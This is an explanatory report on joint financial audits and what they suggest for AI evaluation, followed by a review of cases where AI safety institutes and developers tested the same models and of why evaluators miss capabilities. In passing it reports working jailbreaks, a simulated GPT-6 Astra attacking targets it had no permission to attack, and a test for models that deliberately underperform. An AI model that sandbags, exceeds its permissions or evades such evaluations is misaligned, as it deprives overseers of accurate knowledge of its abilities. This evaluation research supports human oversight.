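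In the worst cases, the second firm was a "lunch auditor", who went to a few meetings, read the plan and the summary, and signed the report. H3C's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, a commentary by the French audit regulator, says this was apparently not widespread, but the name stuck. A 1995 Danish note recommended that both auditors take part in every phase but set no minimum share for either. After a major financial scandal, the Danish parliament passed a law in 2001 that ended the requirement from 2005. According to IFAC, the International Federation of Accountants, the law called joint audits an "unnecessary financial burden on companies". In 2005, 68 per cent of listed companies chose a single auditor, and by 2019, 98 per cent did.

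The change let researchers compare audits before and after it. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017), in *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit*, studied listed Danish companies outside the financial sector from 2002 to 2010. Companies with two auditors paid higher fees than those with one, but their abnormal accruals did not differ significantly. Dijkgraaf and colleagues put the fee difference at about 10 to 25 per cent and report that it faded after three years.

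Holm and Thinggaard (2014), in *Leaving a joint audit system*, found that companies that switched to one auditor saved money only in the short term, and only if one firm had dominated the earlier pair. They think bargaining explains this better than no longer having to coordinate two teams, because auditors had more reason to offer an initial discount where one of them had been dominant. Savings from coordination should have lasted, and companies whose auditors had shared the work more evenly should have saved too.

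In a later study, *From joint to single audits*, Holm and Thinggaard (2018) compared the quality of audits by one of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) with that of joint audits that included one or two of these firms. They found no difference in abnormal accruals. Most of the Danish finance chiefs they surveyed also saw no difference in quality, though finance chiefs have an interest in paying for only one auditor.

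We can learn little from the Danish results about what a diligent second auditor could add, because many second auditors had done so little. Garcia-Blandon and colleagues also point out that in the same years the European Union began to require audit firms to rotate the partner in charge of each audit, which could have affected quality too.

In a study of Danish companies from 2009 to 2012, Dijkgraaf and colleagues found that joint audits shared more evenly between the two firms were of lower quality and cost more. Free-riding or the difficulty of coordinating two equal partners could explain this. But joint audits were voluntary by then and most listed companies had given them up, so those that remained may not have been typical.

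Kuwait abolished its own joint-audit rule in 2016. *Audit quality and abolition of mandated joint-audits* (Van der Zahn and Tebourbi, 2022) followed 132 listed companies until 2019, including 116 that switched to a single auditor. Quality did not fall significantly, regardless of which kinds of audit firm a company moved between. This makes the Danish result less likely to be peculiar to Denmark. But the Kuwaiti study also relied on abnormal accruals, so both studies could have missed the same loss of quality.

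### Why France kept it

France has required two auditors since 1966, partly to make it harder for an auditor to collude with a company's managers. In 1984, it extended the rule to every company that publishes consolidated accounts, which combine a parent company with its subsidiaries. A 1993 code of conduct stopped companies from hiring two auditors from the same network. Since 2007, a professional standard has required the two firms to consult each other, divide the work evenly and review each other's work.

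According to Dijkgraaf and colleagues, H3C presumes under its guidelines that a 60–40 split of hours and fees is balanced. Firms must justify a split beyond 70–30, and H3C never accepts 90–10. The firms also duplicate some work. Each separately studies the company, assesses where its accounts might be wrong and looks for odd patterns in the figures. They then agree a plan and divide the detailed checks between them, so usually only one firm checks any given area.

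*Institutionally Sustaining or Abandoning Mandatory Joint Audits* (Jemaa, Jeppesen and Mhirsi, 2023) explains why France kept mandatory joint audits and Denmark abandoned them. In the 1980s, large audit networks in both countries tried to get around the requirement, which brought them into conflict with local firms. The main French auditors' association responded with a series of new rules that closed the loopholes. Danish local firms mostly just argued for joint audits, which did not stop the practice from eroding.

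This explains why the French rule survived, but it doesn't show whether the rule improved audits. H3C says that the vast majority of French joint audits are now balanced and effective, thanks in part to its inspections. But H3C oversees the system it is defending, and it told Dijkgraaf and colleagues that it had not empirically evaluated the rule's effect on quality. A 2011 report by the French financial markets authority still found some pairs of auditors with very uneven fees.

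### Comparing France with other countries

Every French company that publishes consolidated accounts has two auditors, so researchers have to compare French companies with foreign ones. Garcia-Blandon and colleagues did this for large companies in 16 European countries from 2009 to 2016. After they adjusted for size, debt, growth and other differences, French companies' abnormal accruals did not differ significantly from those of the foreign companies.

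That result does not rule out a sizeable benefit. The estimate for France was about 18 per cent below the average elsewhere, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 41 per cent below to 5 per cent above. French accruals were significantly lower in a comparison that left out Britain and Ireland, where auditors face a different risk of being sued, but not in one limited to countries with a legal tradition similar to France's.

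Their other measure gave the opposite result. The odds that a company had only just beaten its previous year's profit were about 2.4 times as high in France. Garcia-Blandon and colleagues took this as a sign that joint audits may even lower quality, and said that no earlier study had reported such a result. Slow, steady growth could also explain the difference, because it produces many small rises in profit even if the accounts are honest. Sales at the French companies grew more slowly than at the others (3.4 per cent a year against 5.1 per cent) and varied less, and this part of the analysis did not adjust for growth.

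*Mandated joint audits* (Biswas, Lont and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable French evidence. In a large sample of European companies, it found that higher French fees went together with lower audit risk. Audit risk is broadly the risk that an auditor approves accounts containing a serious error. The paper concluded that the extra money pays for extra effort and better audits. Auditors' readiness to issue going-concern warnings also supported this conclusion, although that measure does not show whether the additional warnings were justified.

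None of these comparisons can separate the effect of joint audits from the effects of everything else that is different about France. French auditors also serve fixed six-year terms, and France has restricted the other services they can sell to companies they audit. Either rule could make them more independent. Adding more French companies to a study does not help, because they are all subject to the same combination of rules.

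### Companies that choose two auditors

Sweden seems to offer a better comparison, because some companies there hire two auditors and others hire one. *Do Joint Audits Improve Audit Quality?* (Zerni, Haapamäki and colleagues, 2012) found that Swedish companies with voluntary joint audits had lower abnormal accruals, more cautious accounts and better credit ratings. They also paid substantially higher fees.

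Selection makes this comparison difficult, because careful companies may be more likely to want a second auditor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all companies are careful and have abnormal accruals of 2 per cent of assets, while the careless half have 4 per cent. If 40 per cent of the careful companies and 10 per cent of the careless ones hire two auditors, abnormal accruals will average 2.4 per cent at companies with two auditors and 3.2 per cent at companies with one. Joint audits would then appear to cut abnormal accruals by a quarter even if the second auditor had no effect.

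Zerni and colleagues tried to account for selection by matching companies that had joint audits with similar companies audited by a single Big Four firm. Their results held, which makes selection a less likely explanation. But researchers can match companies only on characteristics they can measure, which don't include managers' honesty. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues report that Swedish companies were more likely to have two auditors if they had strong minority shareholders, who can ask the authorities to appoint a second auditor. Shareholders who do this probably also watch managers closely in other ways.

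Even if the Swedish benefit is real, a legal requirement might not reproduce it. A company that wants a second opinion has a reason to give the second auditor proper access and enough of the work, while one that hires a second auditor only to comply could settle for someone who does very little. Double-checks by hospital nurses showed a similar contrast between voluntary and compulsory checking.

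### Whether the kind of partner matters

The free-riding model predicts that pairing a big firm with a small one will lower quality, but the evidence from French pairs is mixed. Dijkgraaf and colleagues cite one study that found the best results with two Big Four firms, and others that found better results with one Big Four firm and a smaller partner. Two Big Four firms may do worse because they use similar methods and face similar risks to their reputations, which could make each more willing to rely on the other.

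A June 2026 study, *Audit quality in the mandatory joint audit setting*, compared six types of auditor pair at 440 companies in France, Morocco and Tunisia over ten years. Most types did not differ significantly in quality, and including a specialist in the client's industry usually made no difference. The study suggests that mandatory joint audits may even out quality across pairs. Alternatively, real differences may have been too small for its measure to detect. Every company had two auditors, so the results cannot show whether two are better than one.

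Audit fees depend partly on which types of firm are paired. *Audit fees in the mandatory joint audit setting* (2026) found that French companies paid the most when both auditors were Big Four firms, but replacing one with a smaller international firm did not reduce the fee significantly.

### A second firm or a second person

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researchers decide who works under which arrangement. Dijkgraaf and colleagues describe an experiment in which senior auditors and partners from a Dutch Big Four firm judged whether a company could stay in business. Some worked under a joint audit, some expected a review by their own firm and some expected no review. All three groups considered about the same number of facts and took about the same time, but the joint auditors were the least sceptical and those expecting an internal review were the most sceptical. The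 joint auditors may have been less cautious because they would share any blame with another firm.

More sceptical auditors are not necessarily more accurate, though. In *Multiple audit mechanism, audit quality and cost of debt*, El-Dyasty and Elamer mention an earlier experiment in which joint auditors were more accurate than auditors who worked separately. The two results are compatible, since talking to a colleague can correct mistakes even if it also makes each person feel less responsible.

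The second auditor may not need to come from another firm. In Finland and Sweden, two partners from the same firm sometimes sign an audit together. *Benefits and Costs of Appointing Joint Audit Engagement Partners* found some evidence that this arrangement improves quality without raising fees. The benefit came from partners in the same office working on unusually challenging audits. Companies and audit firms choose this arrangement, so selection could again explain part of the result. Still, the finding suggests that an AI evaluator might gain something from a second internal team at little cost. A second team would not help if the whole organisation had become too close to the developer.

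### What a second auditor costs

The usual estimates of the extra cost range from 5 to 50 per cent, far less than a doubling. IFAC found that French audits cost 10 to 28 per cent more than British ones for all but the largest companies. Dijkgraaf and colleagues cite a study that put French fees about 40 per cent above those in Britain and Italy. Most of the audit firms they questioned estimated the extra cost at 5 to 20 per cent, while clients put it at 20 to 40 per cent or even 50. Firms and clients both have a stake in this debate, and fees are an imperfect guide to costs because auditors do not always charge for additional work.

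The extra money pays for the tasks that both firms perform, their reviews of each other's work and the time they spend coordinating. Deloitte, one of the joint auditors of the Dutch airline KLM, told Dijkgraaf and colleagues that it lacked continuous access to information held by the other firm, and that the two divided tasks unnaturally to keep the split fair. It also said that the firms learned from each other and were in a stronger position together when they disagreed with KLM.

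### What carries over to AI evaluation

Joint auditors divide the detailed checks and sign one report, so their record is a guide to how two AI evaluators would do if they shared the tasks and reviewed each other's logs. That record gives little reason to expect that the two would find many more capabilities than one. French joint auditors assess risks separately before dividing the work, and doing the same might help AI evaluators a little, because one could think of a danger that the other missed.

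The record of joint audits is much less informative about double evaluation. Double evaluation would cost far more than an extra 10 to 40 per cent, but it would provide a second attempt, which a joint audit mostly leaves out.

The closest parallel in auditing comes from Egypt. If the Egyptian state owns at least a quarter of a company, a government agency must audit it, and the company may also hire a private firm to audit the same accounts. El-Dyasty and Elamer, who call these dual audits (Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues' term is double audits), studied 1,699 annual reports from 2009 to 2019. Ordinary joint audits had no significant link with abnormal accruals. Companies with two separate audits had larger abnormal accruals, but only of the kind that lowers reported profit. This could mean that the accounts were distorted, or that having two separate auditors made the companies more cautious.

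Neither reading is secure, because these companies also differed in being partly state-owned and in always having the same agency as one of their auditors. The arrangement still shows how separate reports can reveal disagreement. The agency usually qualifies its approval and lists many criticisms, and some companies hire a private firm because they think the agency's report makes them look bad. They usually publish the private firm's report with their accounts, while the agency's goes separately to the stock exchange and the government. A developer with two evaluation reports could likewise draw attention to the more flattering one.

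The experts Dijkgraaf and colleagues consulted thought that audit firms could already maintain high technical quality on their own, which would leave a second firm little to add. AI evaluators with ten business days and few established methods probably miss more than audit firms do, so even a joint evaluation might add more than a joint audit does.

Denmark's experience suggests that a law requiring two signatures, without saying how much testing each evaluator must do, could let one evaluator sign after doing little work. Limits on uneven work like France's would make that harder. But two evaluators could split the work evenly and still both fail to test for the same capability.

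## What happened when two AI evaluators tested the same model

Two AI evaluators can run the same test on the same model and compare their scores, whereas nobody can count the errors that two auditors both miss. Government institutes have done this a few times since 2024. In some cases one evaluator clearly understated a model's abilities, but those were on harmless tasks. On dangerous tasks, the institutes have mostly divided the work or published a single set of results, so it is hard to tell what the second institute added.

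### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. (The US institute, then called US AISI, is now CAISI, and the UK institute is now the AI Security Institute.) The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), a group of government testing bodies, published the scores and the test settings.

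The first test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes had the model reason step by step and gave it eight worked examples, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. Singapore still recorded 89.9 per cent of answers as correct, compared with 94.8 per cent for the UK and 96.4 per cent for the US.

To find out why, the teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to two settings. One was output parsing, the way a program picks out the final answer from the model's text. A strict program might reject "42 apples" if the answer key lists "42". The other was the token limit on the model's reasoning, which can cut the model off before it reaches an answer. Once the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent.

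Singapore first recorded 10.1 per cent of answers as wrong, but the corrected figure was 3.8 per cent, so about six in ten of its recorded failures came from the test rather than the model. A score of 89.9 per cent does not look suspicious on its own, and Singapore might never have searched for a fault if the other two institutes had not scored higher. It could also have compared its result with published scores, because GSM8K is a well-known benchmark, but an evaluator with a new, private test of a dangerous capability has no published scores to use for comparison.

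The second test, SQuAD 2.0, checks whether a model can answer questions about a passage and recognise when the passage does not contain the answer. This time the institutes wrote different prompts to see how much the prompts affected the results. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall, so wrong or missing material in an answer lowers the score.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
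|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The US institute's score was 9.4 points higher than the UK institute's because the US had worked harder on its prompts, not because either had made a mistake. The prompts differed in more than one way, so it is impossible to tell from the scores how much of the gap came from step-by-step reasoning and how much from the detailed instructions. If the test had measured a dangerous capability, the highest valid score would have mattered most, and a regulator who had only the UK's result would have underestimated the model.

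Only the US ran the third test, which covered fourteen languages.

The network acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 were probably saturated, with leading models scoring so high that the results did little to show which was better. The tests were also harmless, and the three teams met every week, so the pilot cannot show how evaluators behave when they work apart or when a bad result would upset a developer. Its lesson is about method, and the parsing fault could distort results more in a harder test. On mathematics problems that the model nearly always solved, the fault lowered Singapore's score by about six points. On a task that a model solves once in ten attempts, rejecting the one correct answer would turn a success into a failure.

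### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In the same months, US AISI and UK AISI tested two leading models before their release. They published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* in November 2024 and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* in December. Both times they described their work as "separate but complementary tests". The technical reports list which tests each institute ran.

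| Subject | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Cybench, 40 public challenges | 47 other challenges, 32 of them private |
| Biology | Five question sets from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark | No published results |
| Software and AI development | MLAgentBench, a public benchmark | Its own tasks |
| Safeguards (Claude only) | Public jailbreaks | Public and private jailbreaks |

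The reports list no capability task that both institutes ran, so the evaluations were split by task. But the institutes covered some of the same subjects, which made the evaluations closer to double ones. For example, both looked for dangerous cyberattack skills, so each had a chance to find them. Only one institute produced the published biology results, but both names are on the cover, so a reader could easily assume that two governments had checked them.

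The institutes' tests were also not fully separate. The technical report on Claude by US AISI and UK AISI describes a common agent design, in which the model proposes a command, the evaluator's software runs it, and the model sees the output before choosing its next step. Both institutes used the same list of tools, and they discussed methods and findings with each other. If this simple loop failed to bring out some ability, a second institute would not have helped much. In the technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the UK institute noted that it had tried only one type of agent on its cyberattack tasks and could not estimate the upper limit of o1's abilities.

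Some of their methods differed. When Claude failed certain cyberattack tasks, UK staff gave it hints or corrected its steps to find out how much human help it needed. The US institute had specialists from the National Security Agency and the country's civilian cybersecurity agency read the transcripts of o1's attempts.

### Where the two institutes' results differed

The institutes ranked o1 and Claude in opposite orders on cyberattack tasks. In the US tests, o1 solved 45 per cent of the challenges when allowed ten attempts at each, while the new Claude solved 35 per cent. In the UK tests at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, o1 solved 36 per cent and Claude 46 per cent. Either gap could be due to chance, because the US scores had a standard error of about eight points and the UK comparison used only 13 tasks.

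In the US institute's tests, o1 solved three cryptography challenges that none of the other models could solve. It solved one in all ten attempts, another in three and the third in one. The UK institute's main tests, on finding and exploiting security flaws, included no task that only o1 could solve. The two institutes' joint summary therefore put o1 roughly level with existing models, apart from its extra ability in cryptography. Someone with only the UK results would not have known about that exception. The second institute was useful here because it had chosen different tasks.

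On AI development, the US institute gave o1 48 per cent and the UK institute gave it 2 per cent, but the two scores measured different things. The US scale ran from 0 per cent for no improvement in a machine-learning system to 100 per cent for the best improvement by a human, so partial progress counted. The UK institute reported how often the model succeeded at the institute's own machine-learning tasks. Both found that o1 was about as good as the best model they compared it with, so they may not have disagreed at all. But a reader who saw only one score would get a very different idea of o1's ability depending on which one it was.

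The two evaluators agreed most clearly about Claude's safeguards. Both found jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) that worked routinely. Agreement is easier on a question like this because every successful jailbreak is direct evidence that the safeguards can fail.

The o1 tests also show how much one institute's results can vary. The US institute retested the new Claude for comparison, a month after first assessing it. On Cybench, Claude went from solving 13 of the 40 challenges to solving 14. On MLAgentBench, it fell from 57 per cent to at most 49 per cent, which was the best score in a comparison group that included it. The institutes had designed their November agents to work particularly well with Claude, which may explain the fall. If one institute's score for the same model can drop by at least eight points in a month, a similar gap between two institutes is weak evidence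 that either of them missed something.

### How they handled o1's faulty tool use

The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied had trouble using tools and formatting its output. This is a serious problem in an agent test, because a model with the skills to break into a server will still fail if it can't issue the command properly.

Both institutes looked for these errors on a separate set of practice tasks. They changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from mistakes, then ran the full tests. Some problems remained, so they used the practice tasks to make further changes and ran everything again. They still warned that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

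A second institute could not remove this uncertainty, because both had received the same faulty version of the model. It could have helped if the institutes had found different ways around the fault, but their agents had the same basic design. Testing the released model later would have been a better check than having a third institute test the same early version.

Other faults affected only one institute. In the Claude test, changes to the UK's testing system made its Python tool time out, and an ambiguous prompt led the agent to submit some of the flags it found in the wrong format. UK staff fixed the tool and counted those flags as successes. Because the US used different tasks, its results would not have exposed either problem if the UK had missed it.

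### The third joint exercise

By July 2025, the network had moved on to testing agents. In the cyberattack part of its third exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested the same two open models, each varying different settings from a common starting point. This let them examine more settings in the time available. But UK AISI's full report pools the cyberattack results without giving separate scores, so readers can't tell how closely the three bodies' results matched when they used the same settings.

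The exercise did measure how often a model's results vary between attempts. On Intercode, one of the two benchmarks, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not others, and the other model did this on 39. If two evaluators had each attempted every task once, they could have disagreed on about half of the tasks without either making a mistake.

The participating institutes also divided up the transcripts for review and found faults in the tests. One Intercode task told the model to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and this alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed every attempt at another task, and in at least one of those attempts the test machine could not download a file that the reviewers could open in an ordinary web browser. The reviewers found these faults without repeating the test, but they could not tell what the models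 would have scored on a working machine.

The other part of the exercise tested whether agents would help with fraud or leak private information. Singapore ran most of the tests, while other countries translated the tasks and marked the answers. The Canadian team noticed that agents working in Farsi often began a harmful task but only partly completed it. The team judged that the agents were struggling with the translated tools, and expected them to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improved. An evaluator who could not read Farsi might have mistaken the agents' failure to finish for caution.

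Institutes that publish a report together do not necessarily check each other's figures. The main analysis of the third exercise reports that Model E, one of the two cyberattack models, gets worse at higher temperatures, but the list of key findings attributes this to Model F, the other one. The technical report on o1 gives the model's apprentice-level score as 46 per cent in one place and 36 per cent in another. These errors are minor, but a second signatory is supposed to catch such errors.

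### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, assessed the cyberattack abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their results a week after its release. They reported one joint set of scores, so the assessment doesn't show whether they would have agreed if they had worked separately.

On the public benchmark, which uses real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and an earlier Chinese model, GLM-5.2, scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

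In the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

That conclusion depends on a single run. If the two institutes had each made five of the ten attempts, one would have seen only failures. If the model succeeds one time in ten, a new evaluator making ten attempts would see no success about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). So two careful evaluators could easily have reported opposite results, and only the one that saw a success would have been right about what the model can do.

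### What the institutes have agreed since

The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has tried to turn this experience into common practice. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026), which followed talks hosted by CAISI in San Diego, members agreed that evaluators should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report each evaluation separately and check their results for faults, for example by reading transcripts. Members did not settle how much evaluators should share about tests of worrying capabilities, since the details could help someone reproduce the capability. But a second evaluator needs those details to find out why two results differ.

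In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more detailed guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that evaluators comparing models always score answers the same way, but allows them to vary prompts and settings when they want to find out what a model can do. By this distinction, the teams in the 2024 pilot were right to remove Singapore's parsing fault, which was a difference in scoring, while the US institute's better prompts revealed more of the model's ability.

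Under the guidance, evaluators should also check early results against the developer's scores or other published ones, and investigate any large discrepancy. When the benchmark is public, this is an easier alternative to adding a second evaluator, and it would probably have exposed Singapore's fault. But it works only when the two scores differ. If the developer has under-elicited the model and the outside evaluator makes the same mistake, their scores will match and neither will look further. An evaluator who keeps adjusting a test until it reproduces the developer's score could also introduce the developer's mistake into their own results. Blinding the evaluator to the developer's score during testing would reduce that risk.

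The July guidance does not cover tests of agents or how to interpret results, including how to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Both subjects matter a great deal for dangerous capabilities. The guidance does note that many of its recommendations also apply to tests of agents, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

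### Developers and outside evaluators in 2026

A developer and an outside body have assessed the same capability in several recent models, but with different tests. For example, the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) names UK AISI and Apollo Research as outside evaluators of the model's alignment. UK AISI's account of its work before the release, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), reports that the model attacked targets it had no permission to attack more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. This test measured what the model tends to do, so it could not confirm or contradict OpenAI's assessment of what the model can do.

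UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) describes a test in which both models, with their cyber safeguards off, attacked a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. According to the institute's accompanying post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke in on every completed run, though a set-up error had given them extra access at the start. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models.

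The developer and the outside evaluator therefore reached the same verdict, and the evidence for that verdict is strong because it consists of successes. Their agreement is weaker evidence that evaluators working independently would agree, since UK AISI knew OpenAI's rating when it wrote up its own result. It is also little evidence about how often evaluators miss capabilities. Almost any competent evaluator will notice when a model succeeds every time, and a second evaluator is most useful when successes are rare.

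The assessments of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also broadly agreed. Anthropic restricted access to the model in April because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the institute's tests found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on longer simulated attacks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them. These assessments differ mainly in which skill they emphasise, so they add detail to each other's findings more than they verify them.

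### How thin the record is

The table lists the main cases in which more than one body assessed the same model on the same subject. It includes METR's review of Anthropic's report on automated research, although METR reviewed the evidence and did not run a second test.

| Model and subject | Who assessed it | How the results compared | Explanation of any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, mathematics | US, UK, Singapore | Up to 6.5 points apart, then 1.6 after corrections | Answer parsing and token limits |
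| Llama 3.1 405B, reading | US, UK, Singapore | Up to 9.4 points apart | Different prompts |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safeguards | US, UK | Both found working jailbreaks | No difference to explain |
| o1, cyberattack | US, UK | Opposite rankings of o1 and Claude | Partly the cryptography tasks, possibly chance |
| o1, AI development | US, UK | 48% and 2%, but both found it level with the best comparison model | Different tasks and scoring |
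| Two open models, cyberattack | UK, EU, Australia | Pooled results only | Not applicable |
| Kimi K3, cyberattack | UK, US | Joint results only | Not applicable |
| Claude Mythos Preview, cyberattack | Anthropic, UK AISI | Both found a large improvement | No clear difference |
| Anthropic's July 2026 models, automated research | Anthropic, METR | Agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but METR thought an early warning threshold might have been crossed | Different judgements of the evidence |
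| GPT-6 Astra, cyberattack | OpenAI, UK AISI | Agreed on a "Critical" rating | No difference to explain |

The Llama pilot was the only case in which several bodies ran the same test, published separate scores and then traced a difference to its cause, and it tested school mathematics and reading. In none of these cases did a second evaluator get the model to succeed at a dangerous capability test that the first had reported it failing.

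That is weak evidence that such misses are rare. Hardly anyone has tried to repeat a failed test, and an evaluator who did find a miss might tell the developer privately. The published cases are also only a selection. The UK's biology results, for example, are missing.

Outside evaluators may also have fewer chances to test new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that the two companies would not let UK AISI test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. OpenAI must have provided some access, since the institute's December results include GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled. But an evaluator that can test only some models cannot build a consistent record of where its results differ from the developer's.

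None of these exercises compared one evaluator with two under controlled conditions. A fair comparison would need models whose abilities the organisers already knew, so they could count what each evaluator missed. They could train several models to have particular hard-to-elicit skills, then give some to a single evaluator with a double budget and the rest to two evaluators working separately. UK AISI has already run a related "auditing game" that tested ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform. If two evaluators searched the same models for known skills, researchers could calculate a ρ for AI evaluators directly instead of using one from mammography.

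## Why one evaluator finds a capability that another misses

No published case shows a second evaluator finding a dangerous capability that the first missed. But several organisations have changed one part of a test and recorded the effect on the score, which suggests how much two evaluators' scores could differ if they made different choices. Most changes that raise a score bring out an ability the model already had. Others raise it for bad reasons, such as a mistake that makes the task easier, so the evaluator with the higher score is not always right.

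### Computing budget

Every command a model runs and every output it reads uses tokens, the small units of text that models process. When the token budget runs out, the evaluator records a failure, even if the model was one command away from success.

Low limits used to make little difference, because older models soon lost track of what they were doing in long tasks. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the institute and the security company Irregular report that this changed with models released from about November 2025. Each ran some of its private cyberattack tasks with unusually high limits of 50 million tokens per attempt at the institute and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Recent models benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual limits and solved some tasks that no model had solved before.

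In the institute's tests, success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. If those were the chances on a single task, an evaluator making ten attempts would see no success about 60 per cent of the time with the smaller budget and about 3 per cent of the time with the larger one.

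Low token limits also hide the most worrying abilities first. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compared the tokens that models needed with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 of the institute's cyberattack tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. An expert would need about 20 hours for "The Last Ones", the institute's simulated attack on a small company network, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

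The token budget can therefore determine whether a model crosses a threshold. UK AISI estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the leading models, the horizon on cyberattack tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. If the threshold were a full working day of hacking without human help, an evaluator using the smaller budget would place these models well below it, and one using the larger budget would place them well above it. UK AISI itself used the smaller budget for the time horizons it published in May.

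Two evaluators can also get different results from the same number of tokens if they divide them differently. One might use fifty million tokens on a single long attempt, and the other might use them on twenty attempts of 2.5 million each. All twenty short attempts would fail on The Last Ones, but they would work better than one long attempt on a short task where success depends on a lucky first guess. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that repeated submissions helped on most benchmarks, but that the value of larger budgets and parallel attempts varied.

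Limits on running time have the same effect as limits on tokens. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the median time OpenAI's models took to break into a simulated company network, in the test whose results UK AISI published in December, as 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If the institute had stopped every run after a day, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have become failures.

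Stopping early saves money, but less than evaluators might expect. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive. At the average price, ten attempts at the most worrying task would cost about $100, though ten attempts at each of a hundred tasks would cost about $10,000.

More tokens do not always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model reached its best score within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an attack. A model answering biology questions usually cannot check its answers this way, so small budgets probably cause more misses in cyberattack tests than in biology tests.

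MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* likewise found that performance levelled off for models from every period it examined, but that the largest useful token budget grew over time. A limit that was high enough for last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's. An evaluator working alone can check whether the limit is too low by plotting the score against the token budget. If the score is still rising at the limit, the result is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

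### Scaffold, prompts and tools

The scaffold affects how much a model can do with its tokens. If it doesn't help the model keep track of earlier steps, the model may repeat commands that have already failed.

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) lists several ways to improve on a simple prompt. Evaluators can ask the model to break the task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, or have it produce several answers and pick the best. They can also run several copies of the model that criticise each other's work. The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Two equally competent teams could therefore get different results because only one happened to find an approach that suits the model.

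The protocol is a checklist meant to make this work more consistent. Researchers following it should set a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results, run a small pilot and avoid leaking test material into their preparations. They should report which techniques worked and which failed, so that colleagues do not repeat the failed ones. They should also look for glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and try every prompting technique that might help.

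Two evaluators who followed the checklist would still make different choices, because the institute treats the more intuitive parts as norms that are still developing. They might also have different attackers in mind. An evaluator imitating a beginner would leave out techniques that an evaluator imitating a well-funded criminal group would use, and both results could be correct.

The protocol mentions older research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. In early guidelines, METR (2024) advised evaluators to give models a command line, room to reason step by step and a way to manage long tasks, but described these recommendations as informed guesses. Developers now sell agents with these features built in, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, so the older figures are a poor guide to how much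 a better scaffold would improve performance today.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) give more recent estimates in *Frontier Lag*, which is mainly a survey of 18,574 academic evaluations of language models. To illustrate how shortcomings add up, they use published scores on a programming benchmark to estimate that a model keeps 53 per cent of its performance with a weaker scaffold and 69 per cent with weaker tools. These numbers overstate the effects because each comparison also changes the model. For example, the scaffold comparison is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the stronger scaffold and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the weaker one.

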